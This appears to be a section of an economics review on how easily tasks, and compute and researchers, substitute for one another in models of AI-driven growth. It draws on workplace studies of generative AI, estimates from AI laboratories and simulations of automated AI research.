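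Althoff and Reichardt's model of AI and the labour market has an elasticity of substitution of 0.49 between tasks within an occupation. Between occupations, the main version uses 1.57, midway between the estimates by Caunedo and colleagues and by Burstein and colleagues.

A simple calculation shows when each of these two values matters. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks and does a hundred times as much of each as people did, while people do as much of every other task as before. Occupations are divided into two equally important groups, and the table shows the results for different ways of splitting the automated tasks between them.

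| Tasks automated in half of occupations | Tasks automated in the other half | Output, relative to the start | Single σ that gives the same output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 20% | 2.6 | 0.59 |
| 95% | 5% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0% | 24 | 1.57 |

Even when AI does 80% of the tasks in some occupations and only 20% in the others, a forecaster who uses a single σ should set it at about 0.59. The tasks AI doesn't do in the heavily automated occupations limit how much those occupations can produce, so customers can't buy much more of their output, however willing they are to switch to it. The economy-wide elasticity becomes a good choice for σ only once AI can do almost all of some jobs.

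If workers spend the time they save on the rest of their own jobs, output is higher, at 3.8 times its initial level in the first row and 7.4 times in the second, but still far below 24 times.

These results support a σ of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 while AI does only part of most jobs. Korinek and colleagues' 0.5 and *GATE*'s 0.61 are in or very near that range. Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 is slightly below Humlum's 95% range, but would be easier to defend if his estimate includes a lot of task switching. Erdil and Besiroglu's 0.7 would suit an economy in which automation is very uneven across occupations.

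A single σ may also need to rise over time. A forecaster who expects AI to replace entire occupations within a decade has reason to use a higher value than one who expects it to assist with parts of most jobs. But the σ of 10 in one of Epoch AI's remote-work scenarios is more than three times even the elasticity of 2.98 between similar industries. Setting σ at 1.34 or 1.57 for every task would also be hard to reconcile with past growth, because a σ above 1 generally makes growth explode in Aghion and colleagues' research model.

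Althoff and Reichardt's own results depend much less on the elasticity between occupations. They asked several AI models to rate how far AI could speed up, simplify or take over each task. In their moderate scenario, AI can take over 22% of tasks, the cost of those tasks falls by 27%, and average wages rise by 28%. Replacing the single elasticity of 1.57 with the three separate values for occupations, industries and sectors raises the average wage gain only slightly. This is to be expected when costs fall so modestly, since σ also made little difference to Acemoglu's estimate.

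Althoff and Reichardt take all their elasticities from earlier work, including the 0.49, which is Humlum's. Their ratings do not provide a new estimate of σ, because a rating describes how much AI could change a task, whereas σ describes how much more of the task firms and customers would then want.

Humlum measured substitution between three broad groups of workers in a firm, but Althoff and Reichardt apply his figure to tasks within an occupation, using a US database of 19,530 tasks in 974 occupations. It may be much harder to substitute a nurse's record-keeping for giving injections than to substitute one group of factory staff for another. Other tasks, such as writing a report and presenting the same findings in person, may be closer substitutes. Output in the first row of the table would be 1.3 times its initial level if the elasticity within occupations were 0.3, and 5.3 times if it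 were 0.8.

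## Evidence from generative AI at work

Generative AI, which produces text, code and other content on request, speeds up some tasks in a job but not others. Studies of its use at work can therefore provide some evidence on substitution between tasks within a job. Althoff and Reichardt had to borrow an estimate for broad groups of workers instead. If the task elasticity (σ) within jobs is low, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up should soon limit the gains from the time it saves.

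### A job with half its hours sped up

Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week, half of them writing reports and half discussing the reports with clients. AI then lets her write ten times as fast. If she writes the same reports in two hours and works 18 fewer hours, her output stays the same whatever σ is. She could instead keep spending 20 hours on each task and write ten times as much, or divide the 40 hours to maximize her output. The table gives her output as a multiple of its initial level.

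| σ | Output with 20 hours on each task | Output with the best division | Hours of writing in the best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 20 |

An output of 1.8 appears twice, and this is a problem for anyone trying to infer σ from output. It could mean that σ is 0.5 and the analyst kept her old timetable, or that σ is near zero and she moved most of her writing time to clients. In the CES formula, if workers with an elasticity of σ rearrange their hours freely and a researcher assumes they didn't, the researcher will estimate

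$$\sigma_{\text{apparent}} = \frac{1}{2-\sigma}$$

which is never below 0.5. As with displaced workers in a whole economy, moving the freed time can matter more than σ. At a σ of 0.3, it raises the analyst's output from 1.3 to 2.1, and raising σ to 0.6 after that only takes output to 2.4.

Working hours are more informative. If a task becomes $a$ times as fast and the worker divides the week optimally, the ratio of hours on that task to hours on everything else is multiplied by $a^{\sigma-1}$. The worker shifts time away from the faster task when σ is below 1 and towards it when σ is above 1.

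### Less time on email, the same time in meetings

The largest randomised trial of an office assistant measured hours. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports on 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of the workers received Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into their email, documents and video meetings. The trial ran between September 2023 and October 2024. Microsoft asked firms to keep to the random assignment for six months, but some workers in the comparison group got Copilot anyway.

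Workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 31%. Averaged over everyone who received it, including people who rarely used it, the fall was 1.3 hours. There is weaker evidence that regular users finished documents 5% to 25% faster, but they didn't write significantly more of them. They used Copilot most often in video meetings, yet the time they spent in meetings didn't change. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), another Microsoft paper on the early rollout, found that meeting time fell significantly at as many firms as it rose.

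Dillon and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether a change needs other people's agreement. A worker can answer email differently without asking anyone, but shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to cooperate.

Time moved away from the task that AI sped up, which fits a σ below 1. To estimate σ, we would need to know how much faster email became, but Microsoft's data record when people opened messages, not what they wrote. We assume a 40-hour week in which the saved time went to other work. The fall from 11.7 hours of email to 8.1 then implies a σ of about 0.3 if Copilot doubled the speed of email, and nearly 0.6 if it tripled it. If Copilot made email less than about 1.6 times as fast, the formula gives a negative σ, which makes no sense. Workers may not choose how much email they have to deal with, in which case the formula doesn't apply.

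### Saved time in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked Danish workers directly what they did with the time they saved. Their late-2024 survey covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that are highly exposed to chatbots, such as accountants, teachers and software developers. About 85% of users said they moved saved time to other tasks. Around 30% spent more of it on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. (People could give more than one answer.)

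This also suggests that σ is below 1 within jobs, although a teacher who needs only five lesson plans a week will move on to other work once they are done, regardless of how substitutable the tasks are.

Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who adopted chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after the release, and they could rule out average effects above 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people who reported large gains.

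The time savings were too small for this to be proof of a bottleneck. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated average savings of 3% in an earlier version of the study. Suppose a worker does 6% of a job twice as fast, which saves 3% of the week, and uses that time productively. Output rises by 3.1% if σ is near zero and by 4.2% if σ is 1. No study of earnings could detect that difference, especially since employers seem to pass on little of the gain in wages. The study also had no data on firms' revenue after 2022, so it couldn't show whether output had risen.

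Some of the saved time went to new work created by the use of AI. Among chatbot users, 8% had entirely new tasks even where employers did nothing to promote the tools, compared with about 17% where employers encouraged their use. Roughly a third of the new AI-related work was checking AI's output or ensuring that its use complied with rules. If AI makes a report ten times as fast to write but someone must then spend an hour checking it, a researcher who ignores that hour will overestimate the speed-up and underestimate σ.

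### Developers who won't work without AI

Early trials mostly measured how much faster people became at one kind of work. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites studies in which customer-support agents became 14–15% more productive, programmers with an autocomplete tool finished a set task 56% faster, and developers in later field experiments produced 26% more output. These studies measure the speed-up $a$ but provide little evidence about σ, because the researchers chose tasks that suited the tool.

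In METR's first trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks of their own choosing on mature open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task (Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the design). With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR (2026) then repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval: 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

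The problem is that developers didn't want to give up AI. Some refused to take part (METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour), and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

The complaint most relevant to σ is that some developers had begun to take on different tasks that suited AI. This is substitution between tasks, and METR's design removes it because developers must describe each task before they learn whether they can use AI. Such a trial could estimate the speed-up perfectly and still miss most of the change in a worker's total output.

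### Code written and software shipped

Programming leaves a public record of each stage from typing code to releasing a product, so it comes closest to a direct test. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The study wasn't randomised, but the two groups had followed the same trend before adoption, and coding tools without AI had much smaller effects.

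The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review and merge changes, and a release is a packaged version for users. The agents here work under the developer's supervision. We calculated the last column from the model that Demirer and colleagues fitted to the autocomplete results.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Model of autocomplete, σ = 0.25 |
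|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 228% (starting point) |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 19% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 9% |

In the model, each stage combines what comes from the stage before with human effort such as reviewing and coordinating. If output from one stage rises by a factor $G$ and the effort at the next stage stays the same, output there rises by

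$$G' = \left[\theta\,G^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}$$

where θ is the percentage by which 1% more from the earlier stage raises output at the next. The best fit has a θ of 0.75 and a σ of 0.25, slightly below Jones and Tonetti's 0.3.

With those values, more code soon adds little to releases. Unlimited code would raise them by only 9.5%, compared with 9.1% from the increase in code that autocomplete brought. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice what unlimited code could achieve, so they must have helped with later stages too. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the rise in pull requests. In the terms of the growth models, the gain over autocomplete came almost entirely from AI helping with more tasks rather than from improving its help with coding.

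Demirer and colleagues call the exercise behind the 0.25 estimate suggestive, and the result seems to depend almost entirely on the first step, from lines of code to files. If we start the calculation at files and refit θ, a σ of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 fits the remaining stages about equally well. Lines of code are also the least reliable measure in the table, because AI tends to write longer code than people do. Demirer and colleagues reply that this shouldn't affect autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion, but a developer can accept a long-winded suggestion because it works.

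Other evidence on coding agents also casts doubt on lines of code as a measure of output. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an organisation whose AI-written code was heading from 4 million lines a year to 15 million a month, but which could not say what the extra code was worth. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that in a study of 6,000 coding-agent sessions, only 44% of the agents' code survived into users' commits. If much of the extra code is padding, the true increase at the first stage is smaller than 228%, less of it is lost before release, and σ could be higher than 0.25.

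Release counts have a similar weakness because they treat a small fix and a major new version alike. If AI lets developers put more into each release, the count understates the gain and again makes σ look too low. σ could also look too high. The model holds human effort fixed at every stage, but if developers moved time from writing to reviewing, later stages would have grown for a reason unrelated to easy substitution.

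There may be another bottleneck beyond the developer's job. Since mid-2025, new apps in Apple's App Store and new Chrome extensions have appeared much faster, but total use of new releases in their first three months hasn't increased. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users need time to find them.

### Anthropic's estimate with and without bottlenecks

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) estimates how much such speed-ups could add to productivity growth across the US economy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 user conversations would have taken with and without its help. By these estimates, Claude cut the time by about 80% on average. The researchers weighted the savings by how much time each occupation spends on the task and by the occupation's share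 of wages. They calculated that if every firm adopted AI of that quality over ten years, US labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year.

That calculation leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation, and it implicitly assumes σ is 1. Anthropic (2026) revisited both assumptions in January, using a million conversations and a million records from businesses that use Claude through its API. Discounting each speed-up by the chance that Claude succeeds at the task lowers the estimate to 1.2 points for conversations and 1.0 for business use.

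For σ, Anthropic combined the tasks within each occupation using the CES formula and then added up the occupations as before.

| σ within occupations | Extra productivity growth a year |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7–0.9 points |
| 1 | 1.8 points |
| 1.5 | 2.2–2.6 points |

With σ at 0.5 and the discount for failures applied, the extra growth is 0.8 percentage points for conversations and 0.6 for business use. Business use is more sensitive to σ because it is concentrated in fewer tasks, which leaves more of each job without a speed-up.

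The drop from 1.8 to less than 0.9 probably exaggerates the effect of a σ of 0.5. Anthropic's method weights each task by the time it takes today, so it describes the analyst who keeps spending 20 hours on each task. If workers could rearrange their hours freely, then by the formula for the apparent elasticity, a σ of zero would produce the same 0.7–0.9 points, and a σ of 0.5 would produce roughly 1.3. This estimate assumes a fivefold speed-up on a quarter of a job's hours, but the proportions hardly change with other shares. Bottlenecks within jobs could therefore at most halve Anthropic's estimate once people have adjusted their working week.

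The estimate in the same report depends more on which tasks count as sped up than on σ. Anthropic counts a task only if it appears at least 200 times in the sample. Lowering that threshold to 15 raises the estimate from 1.8 to about 5 points a year. The researchers regard the higher figure as an artefact of the larger sample, but it shows how strongly the result depends on the share of work that AI touches. Neither number is a forecast, because both assume AI stays as capable as it was in late 2025.

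A later Anthropic report suggests that people and AI often work together on valuable tasks, whereas Jones and Tonetti assume that each task is done entirely by one or the other. In June, Anthropic (2026) compared conversations about work in the best-paid third of occupations with those about work in the lowest-paid third. In the better-paid work, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn and users took 1.53 times as many turns. People therefore seem to put more into the conversation when AI does more.

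### When the bottleneck is someone else's job

How one worker divides the week gives only a narrow view of substitution, because a firm may be able to hire others to do the tasks that the worker can't speed up. Suppose a team has five people who write code and five who review it, and the product needs both in fixed proportions. If AI makes writing ten times as fast, unreviewed code piles up and the team ships no more than before. A researcher would correctly conclude that σ is zero. But if four of the writers become reviewers, the remaining writer can still produce enough code for all nine reviewers, and the team ships 1.8 times as much even though σ is still zero.

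That kind of change takes a long time. Copilot users had the tool for six months, and the typical user had only one close colleague who also had it. The Danish records stop two years after ChatGPT's release, and Humlum and Vestergaard suspect that some employers are still in the early phase of adoption, when they pay for training and reorganisation and see little return. Still, chatbot users in their data were more likely to change occupation. Those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's, though there were too few of them to move the average. We can't tell how much of this was due to chatbots, since ambitious people may both adopt new tools and change jobs.

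Work can also move to people a study doesn't count. Among Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work because of AI, mostly dealing with pupils' use of it. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* reports that developers who looked faster were creating extra reviewing and maintenance work for their colleagues. A trial that compares users with non-users would record a gain for users and might record a loss for non-users, so it would overstate the firm's gain.

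Early studies of individual workers leave out both the gains from reorganising a firm and the burdens that AI users impose on others. The first omission would make a forecast for the next decade too pessimistic, and the second would make it too optimistic. The evidence favours a σ below 1 within jobs, since workers moved time away from the tasks that AI sped up, and software releases rose far less than the amount of code written. To distinguish a σ of 0.3 from one of 0.6, researchers would have to follow whole firms for several years and record the speed-up on each task, the hours that everyone spends, and the value of what the firm sells.

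## Substitution between compute and researchers in AI research

Forecasts of explosive growth often assume that AI will automate AI research before it automates most other work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to expect this order. AI research is mostly digital, much of it has clear measures of success, and AI companies have unmatched data on their own work. A company can also use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas putting a better chip to use takes years of manufacturing and construction. If research then sped up, the automation rate (x) elsewhere could rise far above its historical level, and growth could explode even with a low task elasticity (σ).

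Whether AI research would speed up depends on how easily compute and researchers can substitute for each other inside AI laboratories, and a σ estimated for the wider economy is a poor guide to that.

### Research tasks and experiments

AI research consists of tasks such as thinking of ideas, writing code to test them and judging the results. Within research, σ measures how well faster coding can make up for a shortage of good ideas. Testing ideas also requires computing power, or compute. A separate elasticity, $\sigma_C$, measures how easily more research labour can make up for a shortage of experimental compute. It is high if researchers can choose their experiments more carefully or learn from small ones, and low if ideas can be judged only in runs nearly as large as those that train the best models.

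If AI did every research task, no human tasks would remain to hold up the others, so σ would hardly matter. A limited supply of chips would still delay research, however, and $\sigma_C$ would determine the length of the delay.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this into a model of a single laboratory:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\varphi}F^{\lambda}, \qquad F = \left[\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_C-1}{\sigma_C}$$

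$A$ is the quality of the laboratory's algorithms, $K$ is experimental compute, $L$ is research labour and γ is the weight of compute in research effort $F$. As before, φ measures how far past discoveries help or hinder new ones, while λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery. Once AI can replace researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more of them, so $L$ grows in proportion to $A$. With all chips fixed, the growth of $A$ then explodes under these conditions:

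| $\sigma_C$ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When $\sigma_C$ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, so extra AI researchers eventually add nothing. An explosion would then require discoveries to get easier so quickly that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

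Chan and colleagues average past estimates from three areas of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a φ of about zero. With those values, growth explodes if $\sigma_C$ is above 1. If $\sigma_C$ is exactly 1, growth explodes only if compute's weight is below about 28%, but Tadepalli cites an estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending.

### Estimates from four laboratories

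Whitfill and Wu estimate $\sigma_C$ from what laboratories did as chips became cheaper relative to staff. If $w$ is the wage and $r$ the price of a unit of compute, then a laboratory that minimises its costs will choose

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma_C\,\ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. That gives only 27 observations, one for each laboratory and year. Headcounts come from the data company PitchBook, and compute prices come from chip rental rates. Wages come partly from company accounts and partly from job adverts and salary websites.

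One version uses all research compute as the input, and the other uses the number of "frontier experiments", meaning how many runs the size of its main training runs the laboratory could do with its research compute. The table gives the estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | All research compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
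| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Wage changes predicted from local pay | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and frontier experiments go together in fixed proportions.

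Both versions start from the fact that laboratories have spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the input is calculations, laboratories shifted their spending towards something that was getting cheaper, which implies that compute and researchers are substitutes. The other version treats frontier experiments as the input. These became more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of a calculation fell. For example, if calculations become ten times cheaper while training runs grow a thousandfold, a frontier experiment costs a hundred times as much. Spending a growing share on an input whose price is rising implies that it and researchers are complements.

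Whitfill and Wu note that if the version with all research compute were right, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate. It changes a great deal, which seems to favour the other version. But they had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This means the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data. It also means that the outcome in their regression is a fixed fraction of training compute, so controlling for training compute was bound to change the estimate a lot.

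The one-third figure is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect $\sigma_C$, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

These estimates barely narrow the range for $\sigma_C$. Even the estimate that indicates substitutes falls below 1, the most important value in the model, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. The open question is whether results from small experiments hold for the largest models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs and that more research could help them do it better, but they call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

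### How high the ceiling could be

Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems, one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of researchers, while the developer now employs thousands. The table shows how a thousandfold increase in research labour changes research effort when experimental compute stays fixed.

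| $\sigma_C$ | Compute has half the weight: 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour | Compute has two thirds of the weight: 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 32 | no ceiling | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 330 | no ceiling | 170 | no ceiling |

If $\sigma_C$ is similar to measured capital–labour elasticities of 0.3 to 0.5, a million AI researchers would at most double research effort. This is the main argument that compute would stop a software-only acceleration. Tom Davidson replied in 2025 that the bottleneck could be much milder, with a ρ of about −0.2, or a $\sigma_C$ of 0.83. Research effort could then rise as much as 32-fold if compute has half the weight, but only 7.6-fold if it has two thirds.

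A ceiling of this kind prevents endless acceleration but still allows a burst of progress. Suppose the efficiency of AI software now doubles every 4.5 months, and each doubling halves the rate of improvement from a given research effort. If effort jumped to 32 times its present level, efficiency would rise 32-fold in about six months, compared with almost two years at today's pace. If effort rose only 4.2-fold, efficiency would rise 4.2-fold in about five months before the burst ended. After either burst, improvement would be slower than it is today unless compute also grew.

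Training compute might impose another limit. Tadepalli reports a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that work much better at large scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and those that would have helped at any scale contributed only a factor of about 2.6. If future improvements are similar, automated researchers could find better algorithms but still lack training runs large enough to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation, that researchers found large-scale methods because laboratories were scaling up and had little reason to look for other kinds.

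### Two conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration

Tadepalli uses a model that excludes experimental compute to examine whether AI labour could keep research accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed human staff. This requires AI both to do more work with the same chips on the tasks it already performs and to take over more of the remaining tasks.

If AI becomes more efficient but can't do a wider range of research tasks, the tasks left to people limit progress, as in the Baumol effect. Efficiency gains are still needed as the range widens, because they act like growth in the number of AI systems doing research. Without them, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks, and diminishing returns to research eventually slow progress.

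Let $g_R$ be the past growth rate of research staff, $g_\nu$ the growth rate of efficiency, and $x_s$ the rate at which better software shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Research accelerates without limit if

$$\frac{g_\nu}{g_R} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{x_s}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} > 1$$

The task elasticity appears only in the condition on the range of tasks. In that condition, $x_s/(1-\sigma)$ is the growth that steady automation would bring if AI labour were unlimited. The same expression applies to the economy as a whole.

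In Tadepalli's central figures, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07 on efficiency. He derives a return of 3.45 on the range of tasks from the growth of time horizons and a σ of 0.61. Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks, so he takes 0.61 from *GATE* and varies σ from 0 to 0.83.

Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 simulated draws of the inputs. In another 37%, only the condition on the range of tasks holds, so when the two conditions aren't both met, it is usually because efficiency progress is too slow. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are too noisy and describe past AI development.

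Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with only 2% for knowing σ. With the other inputs at their central values, the return on the range of tasks is 1.9 at a σ of 0.3 and 1.35 at a σ of zero, so the condition for an explosion would be met even with perfect complements. A low σ could prevent the explosion only if automation were also slower. For example, if long tasks are as common as his lowest tail index implies, an explosion requires a σ above about 0.47.

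Efficiency is hard to measure, and the estimates of annual efficiency progress that Tadepalli combines range from 9% to over 200%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Experimental compute is the most important omission. If $\sigma_C$ is below 1, research could meet both of Tadepalli's conditions and still hit a ceiling. Just counting experimental compute as a past research input would change the central result. Total research inputs would then have grown about 3.2-fold a year, and the return on efficiency would fall from 1.07 to 0.80.

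Other omissions make the model's forecasts too conservative. It always leaves some research to people, so it can't represent full automation. An AI that chooses research directions better than any human might also find ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would, but the model treats it as just a more efficient worker.

### Speed-ups at the laboratories

AI already does a lot of the work at leading laboratories. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

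At that pace, AI would take over about half of the remaining work each year. This is very fast for the wider economy, but slower than the 92% implied by Tadepalli's conversion of time horizons. If better software accounts for 46% of the progress, as he assumes for time horizons, Anthropic's figures give a return on the range of tasks of about 0.95 at a σ of 0.61 and 0.53 at 0.3. Research would then narrowly fail the condition at his central σ, and σ would matter much more than his 2% suggests. Five months of data from one company aren't enough to settle this, especially since people may supervise work that AI could do alone.

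Cunningham and colleagues look instead at how much each improvement in AI raises research productivity. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Past data suggest that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, and that efficiency has grown about as fast as research inputs. For progress to keep accelerating on its own, without more staff or chips, each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%.

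Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point gained by AI models has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold productivity gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the productivity gain per point to be rising.

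Even an acceleration that passes the threshold could be brief. In one example, an AI system depends on two processes whose compute requirements add up, which amounts to a σ of 0.5. If each process uses half the compute and AI reduces one's use to almost zero, total efficiency only doubles.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a more recent assessment by METR concluded that overall capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research, and observed no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. Outsiders can check little of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR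 found most informative.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but not the possibility that bottlenecks appear later, which he always considered more plausible. The ceilings above broadly support his argument. If compute has half the weight, extra labour could never double research effort with $\sigma_C$ at 0.3, and could at most double it with $\sigma_C$ at 0.5.

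The evidence against a low $\sigma_C$ is weaker than that comparison suggests, because compute was also growing and AI labour caused only part of the acceleration. If AI labour caused 60% of the acceleration, the gain from labour was 1.6-fold, which is possible at a $\sigma_C$ of 0.5. At the bottom of METR's interval, even a $\sigma_C$ of 0.3 would be possible.

Data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, also show faster progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of how well its models predict a fixed set of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The trend alone doesn't show how much of this is due to larger training runs, better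 human ideas or AI's own research. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

### From faster research to economic growth

Faster AI research would raise GDP quickly only if the resulting systems were good at the work that limits the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise output. The feedback loop in AI research requires only the narrow capabilities, so algorithms could improve ever faster while economic growth barely changed.

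Current AI progress looks uneven across tasks. Epoch AI finds acceleration mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Kinniment and colleagues find that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. But Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction, where success may take a long time to confirm.

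Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Narrow progress could still spread if AI researchers discover how to make models learn new kinds of work from a few examples, which would raise x across many occupations. Investment could also ease the compute bottleneck before GDP responds much, because a laboratory can buy more chips with its own revenue or investors' money. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year.

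Physical production would respond more slowly. Chan and colleagues point out that even AI far better than people at research might not speed up technological progress much, because scientific experiments, new supply chains and regulatory approval take time.

The earlier calculation from cost shares implies that free cognitive work would raise GDP by 19% at an economy-wide σ of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5, if nothing else changed. A 50% rise within eighteen months would mean growth of about 31% a year, just enough to count as explosive. Sustaining that pace would require machines to take over physical work as well.

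## Forecasts that treat the elasticity as uncertain

Most growth forecasts use one value for the task elasticity (σ), perhaps with a second run at another value. The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence, since estimates for firms and industries mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.9, and some for the whole economy exceed 1. A forecaster can instead run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws σ from a probability distribution thousands of times and calculates growth for each draw. This can change the central forecast as well as the range around it.

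### Why the average σ doesn't give the average outcome

If AI does 90% of tasks in unlimited amounts and the displaced workers stay idle, output can rise to at most $10^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$ times its initial level. For a forecaster who thinks σ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6, the limit is either 2.7 or 31.6, which average about 17. Putting the average σ of 0.45 into the formula gives only 6.6. The results differ because the formula curves upwards, so raising σ from 0.45 to 0.6 adds 25 to the limit, while lowering it to 0.3 subtracts only 4.

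A single best guess for σ can also hide the chance of explosive growth. If the economy took ten years to reach its limit, growth would average 10% a year at a σ of 0.3 and 41% at 0.6. If a forecaster thinks these two values are equally likely, there is an even chance of growth above 30%. But a forecast based on the average σ of 0.45 would show only 21% growth a year and leave out that chance.

Medians avoid this problem. Output rises with σ, so the median σ always gives the median output. If σ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6, the median limit is 6.6 and the mean is about 9.5.

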